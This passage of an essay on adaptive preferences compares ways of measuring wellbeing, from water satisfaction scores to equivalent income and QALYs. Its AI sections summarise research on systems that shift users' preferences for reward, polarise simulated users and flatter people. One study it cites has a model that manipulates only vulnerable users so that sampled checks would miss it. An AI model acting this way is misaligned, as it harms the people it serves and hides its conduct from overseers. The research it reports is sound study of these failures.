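The company could instead score each household against what it thought normal before the campaign. Persuasion would then leave the score at 4, while better supply would raise it to 4.4. But a household that already thought 4 hours normal would start with a perfect 10, so the program could not raise its score by sending it more water. Fixing the standard at the start prevents the program from gaining by lowering people's expectations, but it doesn't correct for expectations that had already been lowered.

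### A person whose preferences can change

Engineers often describe a learning system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. The situation then changes. The system looks for the strategy that earns the largest total reward. The rule that turns actions into rewards, called the reward function, stays the same throughout.

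Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that last assumption. In their version, the reward for a step is

R_θ(s, a, s′)

where s is the situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation and θ is the state of mind of the person judging the step. A state of mind includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The system's action can change the situation, the state of mind or both, so the same action may get a high score from the person as she is now and a low one from the person she becomes. The formula doesn't say which θ to use. Designers have to decide.

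Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every strategy that best achieves it makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have in that case.

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then leaves him alone, he goes back to his ordinary outlook. Bob scores the two actions like this:

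| | Show him conspiracy theories | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his ordinary outlook | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. Bob gives conspiracy theories -100 at the first step, while he still has his ordinary outlook, and 100 at every later step, after they have changed it. Over two steps this totals 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps it totals 100, compared with 30. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore show him conspiracy theories.

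Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with one irreversible change. If the system can earn a higher average reward in the long run by changing the person than by leaving her unchanged, then changing her is the best strategy over a long enough period. In the water example, the campaign lowers the reward only once, and that loss matters less the longer the higher scores last.

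Layard and De Neve could accept this result, since they have no obvious reason to object if Bob is much happier as a conspiracy theorist and his beliefs harm nobody else. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding the scores assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale. If ordinary Bob knew how the system would use his answer, he could report −1,000 to prevent his conversion, and the conspiracy theorist could report 1,000 to bring it about. This is a good objection to adding up reported scores, but it is weaker against a hedonist, who thinks that Bob's pleasure has a real size whatever he reports.

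### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count. They also describe a man named Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though he knows it might not make him happy, but he is doing nothing to become one. An AI assistant could push him into becoming a poet, but he would then hate it. The table shows the best strategy for each man, assuming that Bob starts with his ordinary outlook and that the system plans at least three steps ahead unless its objective requires a different number.

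| Objective | Preferences that count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he has at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | Those he ends up with | Convert him | Push him into poetry |
| Initial | Those he starts with | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Those he has at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
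| Myopic | Those he has now, looking only one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Privileged | One set that the designer picks as correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Unambiguous desirability | All those he could come to have, each of which must rate the strategy at least as good as doing nothing | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Under real-time and final scoring, a system can create the preferences that its actions then satisfy. The landowner's defence of his fence had the same fault. Final scoring is worse, because it makes converting Bob worthwhile even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues give a more ordinary example in which Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it supports her bad diet. She ends up sincerely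 satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

Initial scoring protects Bob only if he starts with his ordinary outlook. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will draw him back if he loses interest. Initial scoring also fails Derek, because his initial preferences give no weight to how he will feel later. The system serves the ambition he started with and leaves him miserable.

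Scoring an AI system against natural shifts, meaning how people's preferences would have changed without it, allows for people changing their minds on their own. But the preferences they would have had aren't a neutral standard. The women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh might well have gone on thinking their water was fine if nobody had intervened. If a consciousness-raising programme were scored by the preferences the women would have had without it, there might seem to be no reason to run it.

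A myopic system cannot plan to convert Bob to conspiracy theories now for a later reward, but it will give them to him if he already wants them. It may also miss delayed harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but makes readers trust the site less tomorrow. A system that looks one step ahead will always choose it. They report that YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid this problem. But a period long enough for the system to account for the harm from clickbait may also be long enough for changing Bob's preferences to increase its total reward.

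A designer who knows which preferences are correct can use those and ignore the rest. But someone has to decide which ones are correct, and this brings back the dispute over Nussbaum's list. Choosing the preferences also doesn't stop the system from influencing people. For example, if the designer picks Derek's ambition, the system will make him a poet who hates poetry.

The two remaining objectives prevent these harms by forbidding most influence. Under constrained real-time scoring, a system could not explain a new medical treatment to a patient if that changed what she wanted. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system under this objective would have to do nothing. Unambiguous desirability allows influence only if every version of the person would welcome it. A woman who now thinks it shameful to protest might rate the programme in Andhra Pradesh as worse than no programme,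 and that rating would rule it out even if she would be glad of it afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues then use the numbers from Bob's case in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates nudges while she is tired and wants them once she has energy. No formula based only on these numbers can make the system get Diana to exercise without also making it convert Bob. A designer can treat the two cases differently only by using information not in the numbers, such as whether the system tells people the truth.

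The examples are simple and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change. Designers of real systems know far less, which makes their problem harder.

### Recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show someone. Carroll and colleagues think that systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to real-time scoring. These systems can gain from changing users' tastes only if their recommendations do change those tastes and users then click more.

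Kasirzadeh and Evans showed in a 2023 simulation that a common learning method can find this strategy. Their system learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, because polarised users were easier to please. The simulation shows what such a system will do if people respond as the simulated users did, but it does not measure how easily real people are polarised.

Research on real users is less clear. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment that changed what 689,003 Facebook users saw in their feeds. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote very slightly less positive ones themselves, but the experiment measured the emotions people expressed, not what they wanted. The researchers chose the change, so the experiment doesn't show whether a system would learn to make it. Kanwal and Tran also report evidence that recommender systems make people's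 choices more alike without the increase in overall satisfaction that an influence incentive depends on.

The economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid people to give up Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. Those who gave it up became less politically polarised and reported higher wellbeing. After the experiment, they used Facebook less than before and valued it less. A company that judges how much good its product does by how keen users are on it may therefore be measuring a keenness that the product itself sustains.

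People wanted Facebook less after going without it, probably because they had learned something about life without it, as the farm labourer might learn about the city. This could also be sour grapes, but they were free to go back when the experiment ended, and many still used it less. By Elster's freedom test, a lack of options cannot explain that.

### Chat assistants that people approve of

Companies often train chat assistants on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Carroll and colleagues compare this to final scoring, because people judge each answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. An assistant can earn approval by being right, but also by flattering people or hiding gaps in its knowledge. AI researchers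 use the term "sycophancy" for telling people what they want to hear. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five leading assistants, and also found that an answer was more likely to win a comparison if it agreed with the user's views.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a days-old update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it was excessively flattering. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later said this had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Tests before the release had given little warning, because the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

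In 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a language model directly on satisfaction ratings from simulated users. The model reliably learned to manipulate the users who would approve of manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations might therefore miss the problem.

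Experiments with people suggest that sycophancy earns approval. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, people who talked to a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

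The most direct evidence on ratings comes from Sharma and colleagues' 2026 study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that might disempower users by distorting their view of reality or their values, or leading them to act against those values. In some, Claude agreed that other people were persecuting the user. In others, it wrote personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings than usual to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

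Ratings fell below the usual level when users seemed to have acted on Claude's values or scripts instead of their own, which suggests that some came to regret it. But users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it kept giving high ratings. Waiting for people's later judgement may therefore help when they can see what went wrong, but it helps much less when the conversation has damaged the beliefs they would need to judge it.

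These studies provide good evidence that approval is a poor target for training, but they are not evidence of adaptive preferences. The person who wants to hear that he won an argument wanted it before he opened the app, and the assistant harms his friendships by satisfying that want. Someone who lets an assistant write all her messages may have become dependent on it, but nobody has taken away her other options. To show adaptation, a researcher would have to show that people stopped wanting something because a system had made it unavailable, or made it seem so. One example would be a tenant who stopped wanting his damp repaired because an assistant had persuaded him that no landlord ever repairs it.

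Assistants can change beliefs of that kind. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it knew basic facts about the person it was addressing. It also cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. This is the reverse of what happened to Bob, and most people would call it an improvement. A system that scored itself by a conspiracy theorist's initial preferences would never try to change those beliefs.

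### Aiming at something other than satisfaction

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) uses Sen's point about adaptation to argue against training AI systems to satisfy the preferences people reveal through their behaviour. A system that learned from the behaviour of people who expect little would be acting on what Gabriel calls "heavily compromised" data. For example, a system trained on Jayamma's behaviour at the brick kiln might infer that she was content to carry bricks for low pay.

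Gabriel considers several other things a system could serve. Following a person's instructions or intentions doesn't help if she never thinks of asking for more. Serving the preferences she would have if informed and rational would correct some mistakes, but not every harmful preference comes from a mistake. Serving her interests, such as health and education, deals with adaptation much better. But Gabriel points out that an action, such as punishing an innocent person to prevent a riot, can be in people's interests and still be wrong.

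Gabriel therefore prefers moral principles that people with different values could accept as fair. These principles might be based on human rights, which many traditions support for different reasons, or on what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. People choosing in this way might well insist that AI should benefit the worst-off, since they could be among them.

The main objection is that actual agreement may be no more reliable than actual satisfaction. People who have learned to expect little may accept principles that give them little, and some people have no say at all. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in which companies had written the largest share, while Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented. Asking what people would agree to if they did not know who they were avoids this problem, but somebody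 still has to work out the answer. The principles also offer little guidance on what an assistant should do when a user asks for help with her diet.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and argue that preferences should not be the basic target. They call the usual approach "preferentist", a word they take from Baber. A person's preferences change over time and depend on her situation, so it is often unclear what it would mean to satisfy them. They argue that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role.

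This fits how people judge other helpers. A good doctor tells a patient about a treatment the patient has never heard of, even if she seems content without it. If an assistant were judged partly on whether it told people about options they had overlooked, it could not meet that standard by lowering their expectations.

But in Sen's account of the family, low expectations do damage during negotiation. The wife who counts her husband's food as part of her own interest may readily agree, when negotiating standards for a household assistant, that it should serve him first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that promote mutual benefit and limit harm. That would help, but those aims would have to override some of what the negotiators say they want.

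Economists have begun to ask a similar question about a future with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most valuable mental work. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that satisfying people's preferences may not improve their wellbeing, because a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. Ruan proposes to measure value by how much something adds to people's lasting capability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. The measure would also account for who benefits, and gains elsewhere could not offset the most serious shortfalls. By this standard, the water company's campaign has no value, because the households can do no more than before.

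Ruan also draws on Perrier's 2026 work on welfare economics after AGI, which considers both AI systems that act for people and systems that manipulate their choices. Economists often defend competitive markets by showing that, under certain conditions, nobody could get more of what they want without someone else getting less. That result is much less reassuring if sellers' AI systems have shaped what people want, which is Elster's argument about the fence applied to a whole market.

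Ruan's theory leaves the hardest decisions for later, including which dimensions of flourishing to use, where to set the minimum levels and how to weigh one person's gain against another's. Ruan deliberately leaves out equations until people have made these choices openly, which is reasonable, but a developer cannot train a system on the theory as it stands. If developers eventually measured flourishing by asking people whether they were flourishing, the incentive to influence people would return.

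### Limiting how far a system may change people

Another approach keeps people's wellbeing as the goal but restricts how a system may pursue it. Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints:

- The system should not increase conflict between a person's short-term wants and her deeper values.
- She should still endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- The system may shift her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
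- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where they affect what she wants.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Suppose the limit on shifting preferences lets the water company's campaign lower what each household thinks normal by only one hour, from 10 to 9. A persuaded household's score rises from 4 to about 4.44, and with 80 households persuaded, the average is about 4.36. Better supply gives 4.4, which is slightly higher. But if persuasion cost slightly less, at 4 per household, the company could reach all 100 households and raise the average to 4.44, so persuasion would again score higher than better supply. A limit that sounds strict may therefore be too loose if influence is cheap enough. The constraint on beliefs would help more here, provided that 5 hours really isn't normal.

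The first two constraints protect only weakly against adaptation. The woman who thinks girls have no use for schooling has wants and values that fit together, which was Colburn's objection to Bovens. She may also look back on her life and endorse it. A system could satisfy both constraints by shaping someone's wants and values this thoroughly.

Kanwal and Tran concede the main objection to their proposal. Comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention is a good way to limit manipulation, but not when their preferences already reflect something like discrimination or addiction. In such cases a system may have to intervene to protect a person's agency. The constraints do not settle when it may intervene or which changes would be improvements, and Kanwal and Tran leave both questions as further moral choices.

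Tomašev and colleagues worry about the opposite danger, that an assistant may prevent people from changing. They model 1,000 people, each with an assistant that learns their values from their past behaviour and then draws them back towards those values. Meanwhile, the norms of the society around them drift. If the norms move at speed v, each person ends up trailing behind them by

lag = v × (1 + α ÷ λ) ÷ w

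where α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards her past values, λ is how fast it updates its picture of her and w is how fast she adapts by herself. With no pull, the lag is v ÷ w. In the standard version of the model, α and λ are equal, so the assistant doubles the lag. If the pull is five times as strong, the lag is six times what it would have been without the assistant.

People in the model may not notice that they and the assistant are falling further behind, because the assistant still agrees with them and they go on trusting and using it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the pull when someone is out of step with her surroundings, and updating the assistant's picture of her faster. In their simulations, these changes let people recover much sooner from a sudden change in norms.

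Tomašev and colleagues define a person's utility by how closely her values match the norms around her. Utility is 1 for a perfect match and about 0.14 at a distance of one unit. Suppose a woman believes she is entitled to as much food as her husband, but her community believes women should eat last. If she is one unit away from its norms, she can raise her utility from about 0.14 to 1 by adopting them. The assistant they recommend would give less weight to her earlier values because she disagreed with her neighbours, which would make it easier for her to give in.

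Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims with this definition, and that resisting society can be morally necessary. The definition may still be useful as a model of how values change, but using it as a target for an assistant would have the same fault as the water score, which is a perfect 10 whenever a household has learned to expect exactly what it gets.

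## Measures that do not improve when expectations fall

The water company's campaign would have been pointless if officials had judged the company by the hours of water it supplied, because leaflets don't increase the supply. But hours of water don't show whether a household would rather have had a better road, while satisfaction scores do reflect people's priorities to some extent. A better measure would reflect what people care about without improving when someone lowers their expectations.

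### Equivalent income

The economists Marc Fleurbaey, Erik Schokkaert and Koen Decancq look for such a measure by separating how a person ranks the lives she might lead from the standard by which she judges the life she has. Both influence her satisfaction score.

In *What good is happiness?*, Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq (2008) compare an average Icelander with a degree, who can expect to live 81.5 years on $36,510 a year, with an average Sierra Leonean without schooling, who can expect 41.8 years on $806. If each has adapted to life at home, the two might report the same satisfaction. Yet both would very probably prefer the Icelander's life, so the paper concludes that anyone who calls the two lives equally good is contradicting both people. It makes a similar point about economic growth, arguing that people in the 1960s would gladly have accepted twice the income and ten more years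 of life, even though satisfaction has hardly risen since.

Their alternative is equivalent income, which is the income that, together with good health, a person would find exactly as good as her actual situation. Suppose Ruth and Omar each have 1,000 a month and poor health, and each would give up 400 a month to be well. For both of them,

equivalent income = 1,000 − 400 = 600

Ruth expects little and reports a satisfaction of 8, while Omar reports 4. A government that ranked people by satisfaction would help Omar first, but he and Ruth have the same equivalent income. If a campaign convinced Omar that everyone his age is ill, his satisfaction might rise to 8 too. His equivalent income would stay at 600 as long as he would still give up 400 of his income to be well.

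Economists need to know what people would give up for good health, but they can't learn this from shopping habits because nobody can simply buy it. Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert describe two other methods in a later handbook chapter. Researchers can ask people directly, as in a survey in Marseilles, though economists disagree about how far to trust the answers. Researchers can also use satisfaction surveys to estimate what people would give up. If Ruth's low standards raise her satisfaction by the same amount whether she is ill or well, that amount cancels out when we compare the two.

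Fleurbaey and colleagues tried the second method on 5,340 Russians surveyed in 2000, using household spending in place of income. A simplified version of the calculation is

equivalent spending = actual spending × e^(−d × h ÷ s)

where d is how many points a person's health is below the reference level, h is how much one point of health adds to satisfaction, and s is how much satisfaction rises when spending grows about 2.7 times. For older people without higher education, h was 0.276 and s was 0.217. Someone in this group who spends 1,000 and is one point short of good health would have an equivalent spending of about 280. For younger people h was only 0.078, which gives about 700.

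The figure of 280 seems very low, and it depends heavily on s. If spending mattered 50% more, the figure would be about 430. An official could trust the method to show that poor health is a greater loss for older Russians than for younger ones, but should be wary of the exact amounts. The choice of measure also affects who gets help. *Happiness, equivalent incomes and respect for individual preferences* (Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, 2015) used Russian data from 1995 to 2003 and found that equivalent income, spending and satisfaction identify different groups as worst off.

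### When the desire itself disappears

Decancq and colleagues quote David Hume's remark that a desire vanishes as soon as we learn that we cannot satisfy it. If Hume is right, equivalent income has a serious weakness. Suppose Ruth has been ill for so long that she has lost interest in being well and would now give up only 100 a month to be healthy. Her equivalent income would then be only 100 a month below her actual income, however severe her illness.

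| | Income | Would give up for good health | Equivalent income | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 4 |
| Ruth at first | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 8 |
| Ruth after years of illness | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 8 |

Ruth's score has risen by half, although she is as ill as before and no richer. According to Decancq and colleagues, a psychological change affects equivalent income only if it alters how a person trades one part of life against another. Equivalent income therefore corrects for scale shifts, low standards, and cases where people stop minding an illness but would still pay as much to be rid of it. It doesn't correct for adaptive preferences, because they alter those trade-offs.

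The same weakness can make a good programme look harmful. Suppose a woman in Andhra Pradesh has an income of 1,000 and would give up 50 of it for clean water before the consciousness-raising programme, but 300 afterwards. Her equivalent income falls from 950 to 700, even though her water supply has not changed. An official could avoid recording this as a loss by using one set of preferences for both dates, but would have to choose between her old preferences, by which clean water is worth 50 to her, and her new ones, by which it is worth 300.

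Fleurbaey and colleagues admit that "questionable social customs" may have shaped what people want. They would respect a person's ranking only where there is no reason to think it flawed, and they argue that measuring satisfaction instead does not correct a flawed one. They are right about Ruth, since her satisfaction score of 8 did not reflect her illness even before she stopped caring about being well. But officials would still need a way to tell which rankings are flawed, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

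Decancq and colleagues also doubt that someone who has been ill for years, or disabled from birth, can say what good health would be worth to her, so they suggest using a range. If Ruth can say only that she would give up between 100 and 500, her equivalent income is between 500 and 900. An official who is most worried about overlooking hardship could use the lower figure.

Equivalent income also has the drawback that it makes people responsible for their preferences. This seems fair when the wine lover gets no extra money for his expensive tastes, but it is harsh on Ruth, who would get less help because her illness has worn down her hopes. Equivalent income also allows money to make up for anything. If a slave with 1,000 a month would give up 400 of it to be free, his equivalent income is 600. His master could raise it to 1,000 by adding 400 to his allowance, without freeing him, provided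 that he still valued his freedom at 400.

### Indicators and guaranteed minimums

A government can avoid these problems by leaving desires out of the measure. It could record how many homes have clean water, how many children finish school and how many adults have untreated high blood pressure. These figures measure capability, or are at least evidence of it, and persuading Ruth to accept her illness would not improve any of them.

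Low expectations can still distort an indicator, as Robeyns warned, especially if officials rely on people's own answers. But an indicator that counts college students will fall if girls have learned that college is not for them. That error is much less dangerous than the one in satisfaction scores, because it gives an official who wants better figures a reason to raise the girls' hopes.

Unlike an indicator, a guaranteed minimum gives each person a claim to a certain amount. But if people have to apply, the government saves money whenever someone entitled to help doesn't apply because they don't expect to get it. A guarantee is safer from adaptation if the government pays it automatically or seeks out the people who are missing out.

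The most common objection to both is that someone has to choose what goes on the list. Equivalent income doesn't entirely avoid this. In their Russian study, Fleurbaey and colleagues counted health, housing and unemployment as parts of a good life but treated marriage as something that only affects a person's standards or preferences. They accept that this was an ethical choice and that others might make it differently.

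It may seem harmless to say at least that anyone who has more of everything on the list is better off. Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that even this can conflict with letting people judge their own lives. Suppose Anna cares mostly about health and Ben mostly about income, and that a reform would change what they have as follows:

| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Income 1,200, health 5 | Income 600, health 8 |
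| Ben | Income 1,100, health 4 | Income 700, health 9 |

Anna prefers her life after the reform, and Ben prefers his life before it. If we accept both their judgements and also the rule about having more of everything, then:

1. Anna after the reform is better off than Anna before it, because she says so.
2. Anna before the reform is better off than Ben before it, because she has more of both goods.
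3. Ben before the reform is better off than Ben after it, because he says so.
4. Ben after the reform is better off than Anna after it, because he has more of both goods.

Anna after the reform would therefore be better off than herself, which is a contradiction. Improving the list will not help. To escape the contradiction, we have to overrule somebody's judgement of their own life or accept that a person with more of everything may be worse off. The conflict is probably less common for basic necessities, since few people would give up clean water for a little more income, but we can't rule it out.

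Fixed targets are also easy to game. Suppose the water company must give every household at least 6 hours a day. Of its 100 households, half get 5 hours and half get 1, and it has 50 more hours a day to share out. If it is judged by how many households meet the target, it will do best by giving all 50 hours to the households that already get 5. Squaring each household's shortfall before adding them up makes large shortfalls count for much more, so the company would do better by helping the households that get 1 hour. Economists use similar formulas to measure poverty.

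| What the company does | Households below 6 hours | Total hours short | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 300 | 1,300 |
| Gives 1 hour to each household on 5 | 50 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Gives 5 hours to ten households on 1 | 90 | 250 | 1,050 |
| Gives 1 hour to each household on 1 | 100 | 250 | 850 |

If a regulator counts the households below the minimum, the company can improve its result most easily by helping those just below it, whereas squaring the shortfalls rewards the company most for helping those furthest below. But neither method stops the company from running the water at three in the morning, when nobody can use it. A satisfaction survey might well reveal this, because people who had been promised 6 hours would be angry. Satisfaction can therefore be a useful check on an indicator even when it would be a bad target.

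### Records of redress

Supply figures can show that a household is short of water, but not whether anyone has remedied a particular wrong. To track that, an official can record what happened, who was responsible, whether they removed the cause, and whether the victim got back what she lost. If a tenant complains of damp, her complaint stays open until the wall is dry, even if she becomes more content before then.

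Organisations usually start such records from complaints, so the records still depend on what people expect. Suppose pipes burst at 100 homes in one year. Forty households complain, and the company repairs 20 of the pipes. It then runs a campaign to persuade people that burst pipes are normal. The next year there are another 100 bursts, but only 16 households complain and the company repairs only 12 pipes.

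| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Burst pipes | 100 | 100 |
| Complaints | 40 | 16 |
| Repairs | 20 | 12 |
| Repairs as a share of complaints | 50% | 75% |
| Repairs as a share of burst pipes | 20% | 12% |

If officials compare repairs with complaints, the company looks better in the second year, even though it repaired a smaller share of burst pipes. Fear would reduce complaints just as low expectations do, so Colonel Lloyd's plantation could easily have had no complaints on record after he sold the man who criticised him.

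Officials therefore have to look for wrongs themselves. Inspectors could check what Jayamma's kiln pays women without waiting for her to object. But inspectors generally record only what the rules count as wrong. Where the law forbids women to own land, an official who turns away the farmer's wife has broken no rule, so nobody will record it. A record of redress can show whether people have received what the law says they are owed, but not whether the law is just.

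These records also miss Tiny Tim's need for a wheelchair, because nobody injured him and so there is no wrong to enter. A count of closed cases gives a burst pipe and a poisoned well equal weight unless someone decides how serious each is. If a complainant drops her case, the official needs to know whether she did so freely or because she was afraid of losing her job. Some organisations might close a case once the complainant says she is satisfied, which would make the record a measure of satisfaction again.

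### Whose view of an illness counts

Many health agencies decide which treatments to pay for using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in worse health as a fraction. One method for finding the fraction, called time trade-off, asks people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with an illness. If the answer is six, a year with the illness counts as 0.6. Time trade-off works like equivalent income, with years in place of money.

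Patients generally put a higher value on life with their condition than people who only imagine having it. Suppose that paralysed patients value a year with paralysis at 0.8 and the general public values it at 0.5. The choice between these figures affects two kinds of treatment in opposite ways:

| Treatment | QALYs by patients' values | QALYs by the public's values |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a paralysed person alive for ten more years | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
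| Cures paralysis for someone who would live ten years anyway | 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 | 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 |

Neither the public's values nor the patients' values are consistently better for disabled people. An agency that used the public's values would be less willing to pay to keep paralysed people alive, the sort of result that Barnes and other defenders of disabled people's testimony fear. If it used the patients' values instead, it would be less willing to pay for a cure, because the patients have learned to live well without one.

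The main argument for asking patients to value health states is that they know what the illness is like. *Health State Utilities Associated With Treatment Burden in Cystic Fibrosis* adds that this matters most when treatment involves procedures that outsiders rarely see. The public may be guessing, since interviewers typically describe a health state without saying how it feels to live in it, as Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya (2013) point out in *Sick but satisfied*. The usual argument for asking the public is that everyone pays for the health service and anyone might need it.

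Patients don't always give higher values than the public, however. *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* found that the public rated life with this mild cancer lower than survivors did, but it cites another study in which people with bowel or breast cancer gave lower values than the public. Adaptation can't be the only difference between the two groups. Some patients may also know about hardships that the public fails to imagine.

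In *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002) examine the moral arguments against using ratings from patients who have adapted. They conclude that most of the arguments fail but several survive, and they would not rely on patients or the public alone. They argue that even if the public should have the final say, its representatives must first hear and understand how patients value their lives.

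Stolk and van Nooten (2005), in *Values for Resource Allocation Should Expose the Adaptation Process, Not the Outcome*, respond that the values should show how patients adapted. One patient may rate her life highly after mastering a wheelchair and finding new work, and another after forgetting what it was like to be free of pain. The first has made her life better, while the second may only have lowered her standard. A single number does not distinguish between them, but members of the public who heard both stories could take the difference into account.

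Official practice mostly favours the public's values, and assessment bodies in the United States, Britain and Canada require them where possible. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments to fund. Under the rules quoted in NICE's *Modular update*, patients report their own health, and a representative sample of the public determines how much that state of health is worth.

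Patients report their health on the EQ-5D, a questionnaire covering mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. The newer version has five levels for each, giving 3,125 possible combinations. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) describes interviews in which members of the public valued 102 of these combinations by time trade-off. According to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the British drug industry's trade association, NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the results.

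Lamb reports that the new values will tend to make treatments that extend life look better value, and treatments that only improve it look worse. In an analysis that NICE published during its consultation, the cost per QALY of medicines that do not extend life rose by 59% on average. At that average, a medicine that cost £20,000 per QALY would now cost £31,800. The same thing happens in the paralysis example when values for ill health go up, though here the agency only replaced one set of public values with another. Patients with long-term conditions can therefore lose access to a medicine even if no one has asked whether they have adapted.

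Sweden gives patients more weight. In December 2025 its pharmaceutical benefits agency, TLV, circulated a draft of new pricing rules, *Nya allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2025). Under the draft, QALY values must start from how patients with the condition describe their own quality of life. Researchers may ask patients to value it directly or to fill in a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D. Researchers who use a questionnaire must say how they turned the answers into values, but the draft does not prescribe a method, so it seems to allow the public's values as well. The agency has applied the final version, *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026), since 1 October.

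In the British system, a patient's lowered hopes do not change the value the public places on her condition, but they can change how she describes it on the questionnaire. If she has come to think of a painful walk to the shops as normal, she may report slight problems with walking where she once reported moderate ones, and the agency will record an improvement.

### A floor with satisfaction above it

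Since each measure has a different weakness, a government could combine them. Under a mixed rule, it first secures certain rights and capabilities for everyone and counts satisfaction only above that floor. If the floor for water is 6 hours of supply, the company gets no credit for persuading a household with 4 hours to be content. Once every household has 6 hours, the government can use satisfaction to decide whether the company should spend its money on longer hours, better pressure or lower bills.

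The rule protects only what the floor includes. Above 6 hours the company can again raise its score by lowering expectations, so some limit on persuasion is still necessary. The floor also can't have absolute priority. If no treatment could bring one very ill person up to the minimum for health, a government that had to keep trying would never have money for anything else. In practice the government would have to give the floor great but not absolute weight, and someone would have to decide how much.

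Welfarists object that such rules override what people say they want. Suppose a government pays 300 a year for a girl's school place, but neither she nor her parents want it, and all of them would be more satisfied with the cash. Richard Layard, whom Fleurbaey and colleagues quote, replies to the adaptation argument that if we dismiss people's feelings as false consciousness, "we play God and decide what is good for others". The objection has some force, because a rule that ranks people by what they have will sometimes contradict their own judgement, as the example of Anna and Ben shows.

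But a government that maximises satisfaction overrides people too. If it treats the Sierra Leonean's life as no worse than the Icelander's because both report the same score, it ignores the Sierra Leonean's own view that the Icelander's life is better. A welfarist who wants to follow people's wishes should therefore prefer a measure like equivalent income to a satisfaction score. Decancq and colleagues also point out that Americans seem to mind inequality less than Europeans do. If only satisfaction mattered, inequality would therefore be less of a problem in the United States. Decancq and colleagues reject this conclusion because they think inequality is a question of justice even when people don't seem to care about it.

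A government could try to answer the welfarist objection by letting people sell what the floor guarantees them. Ruth would then sell her claim to treatment for a little over 100 a month, while Omar would want more than 400. Officials trying to save money would go to Ruth first, and the people who had lost the most hope would give up their rights for the least money.

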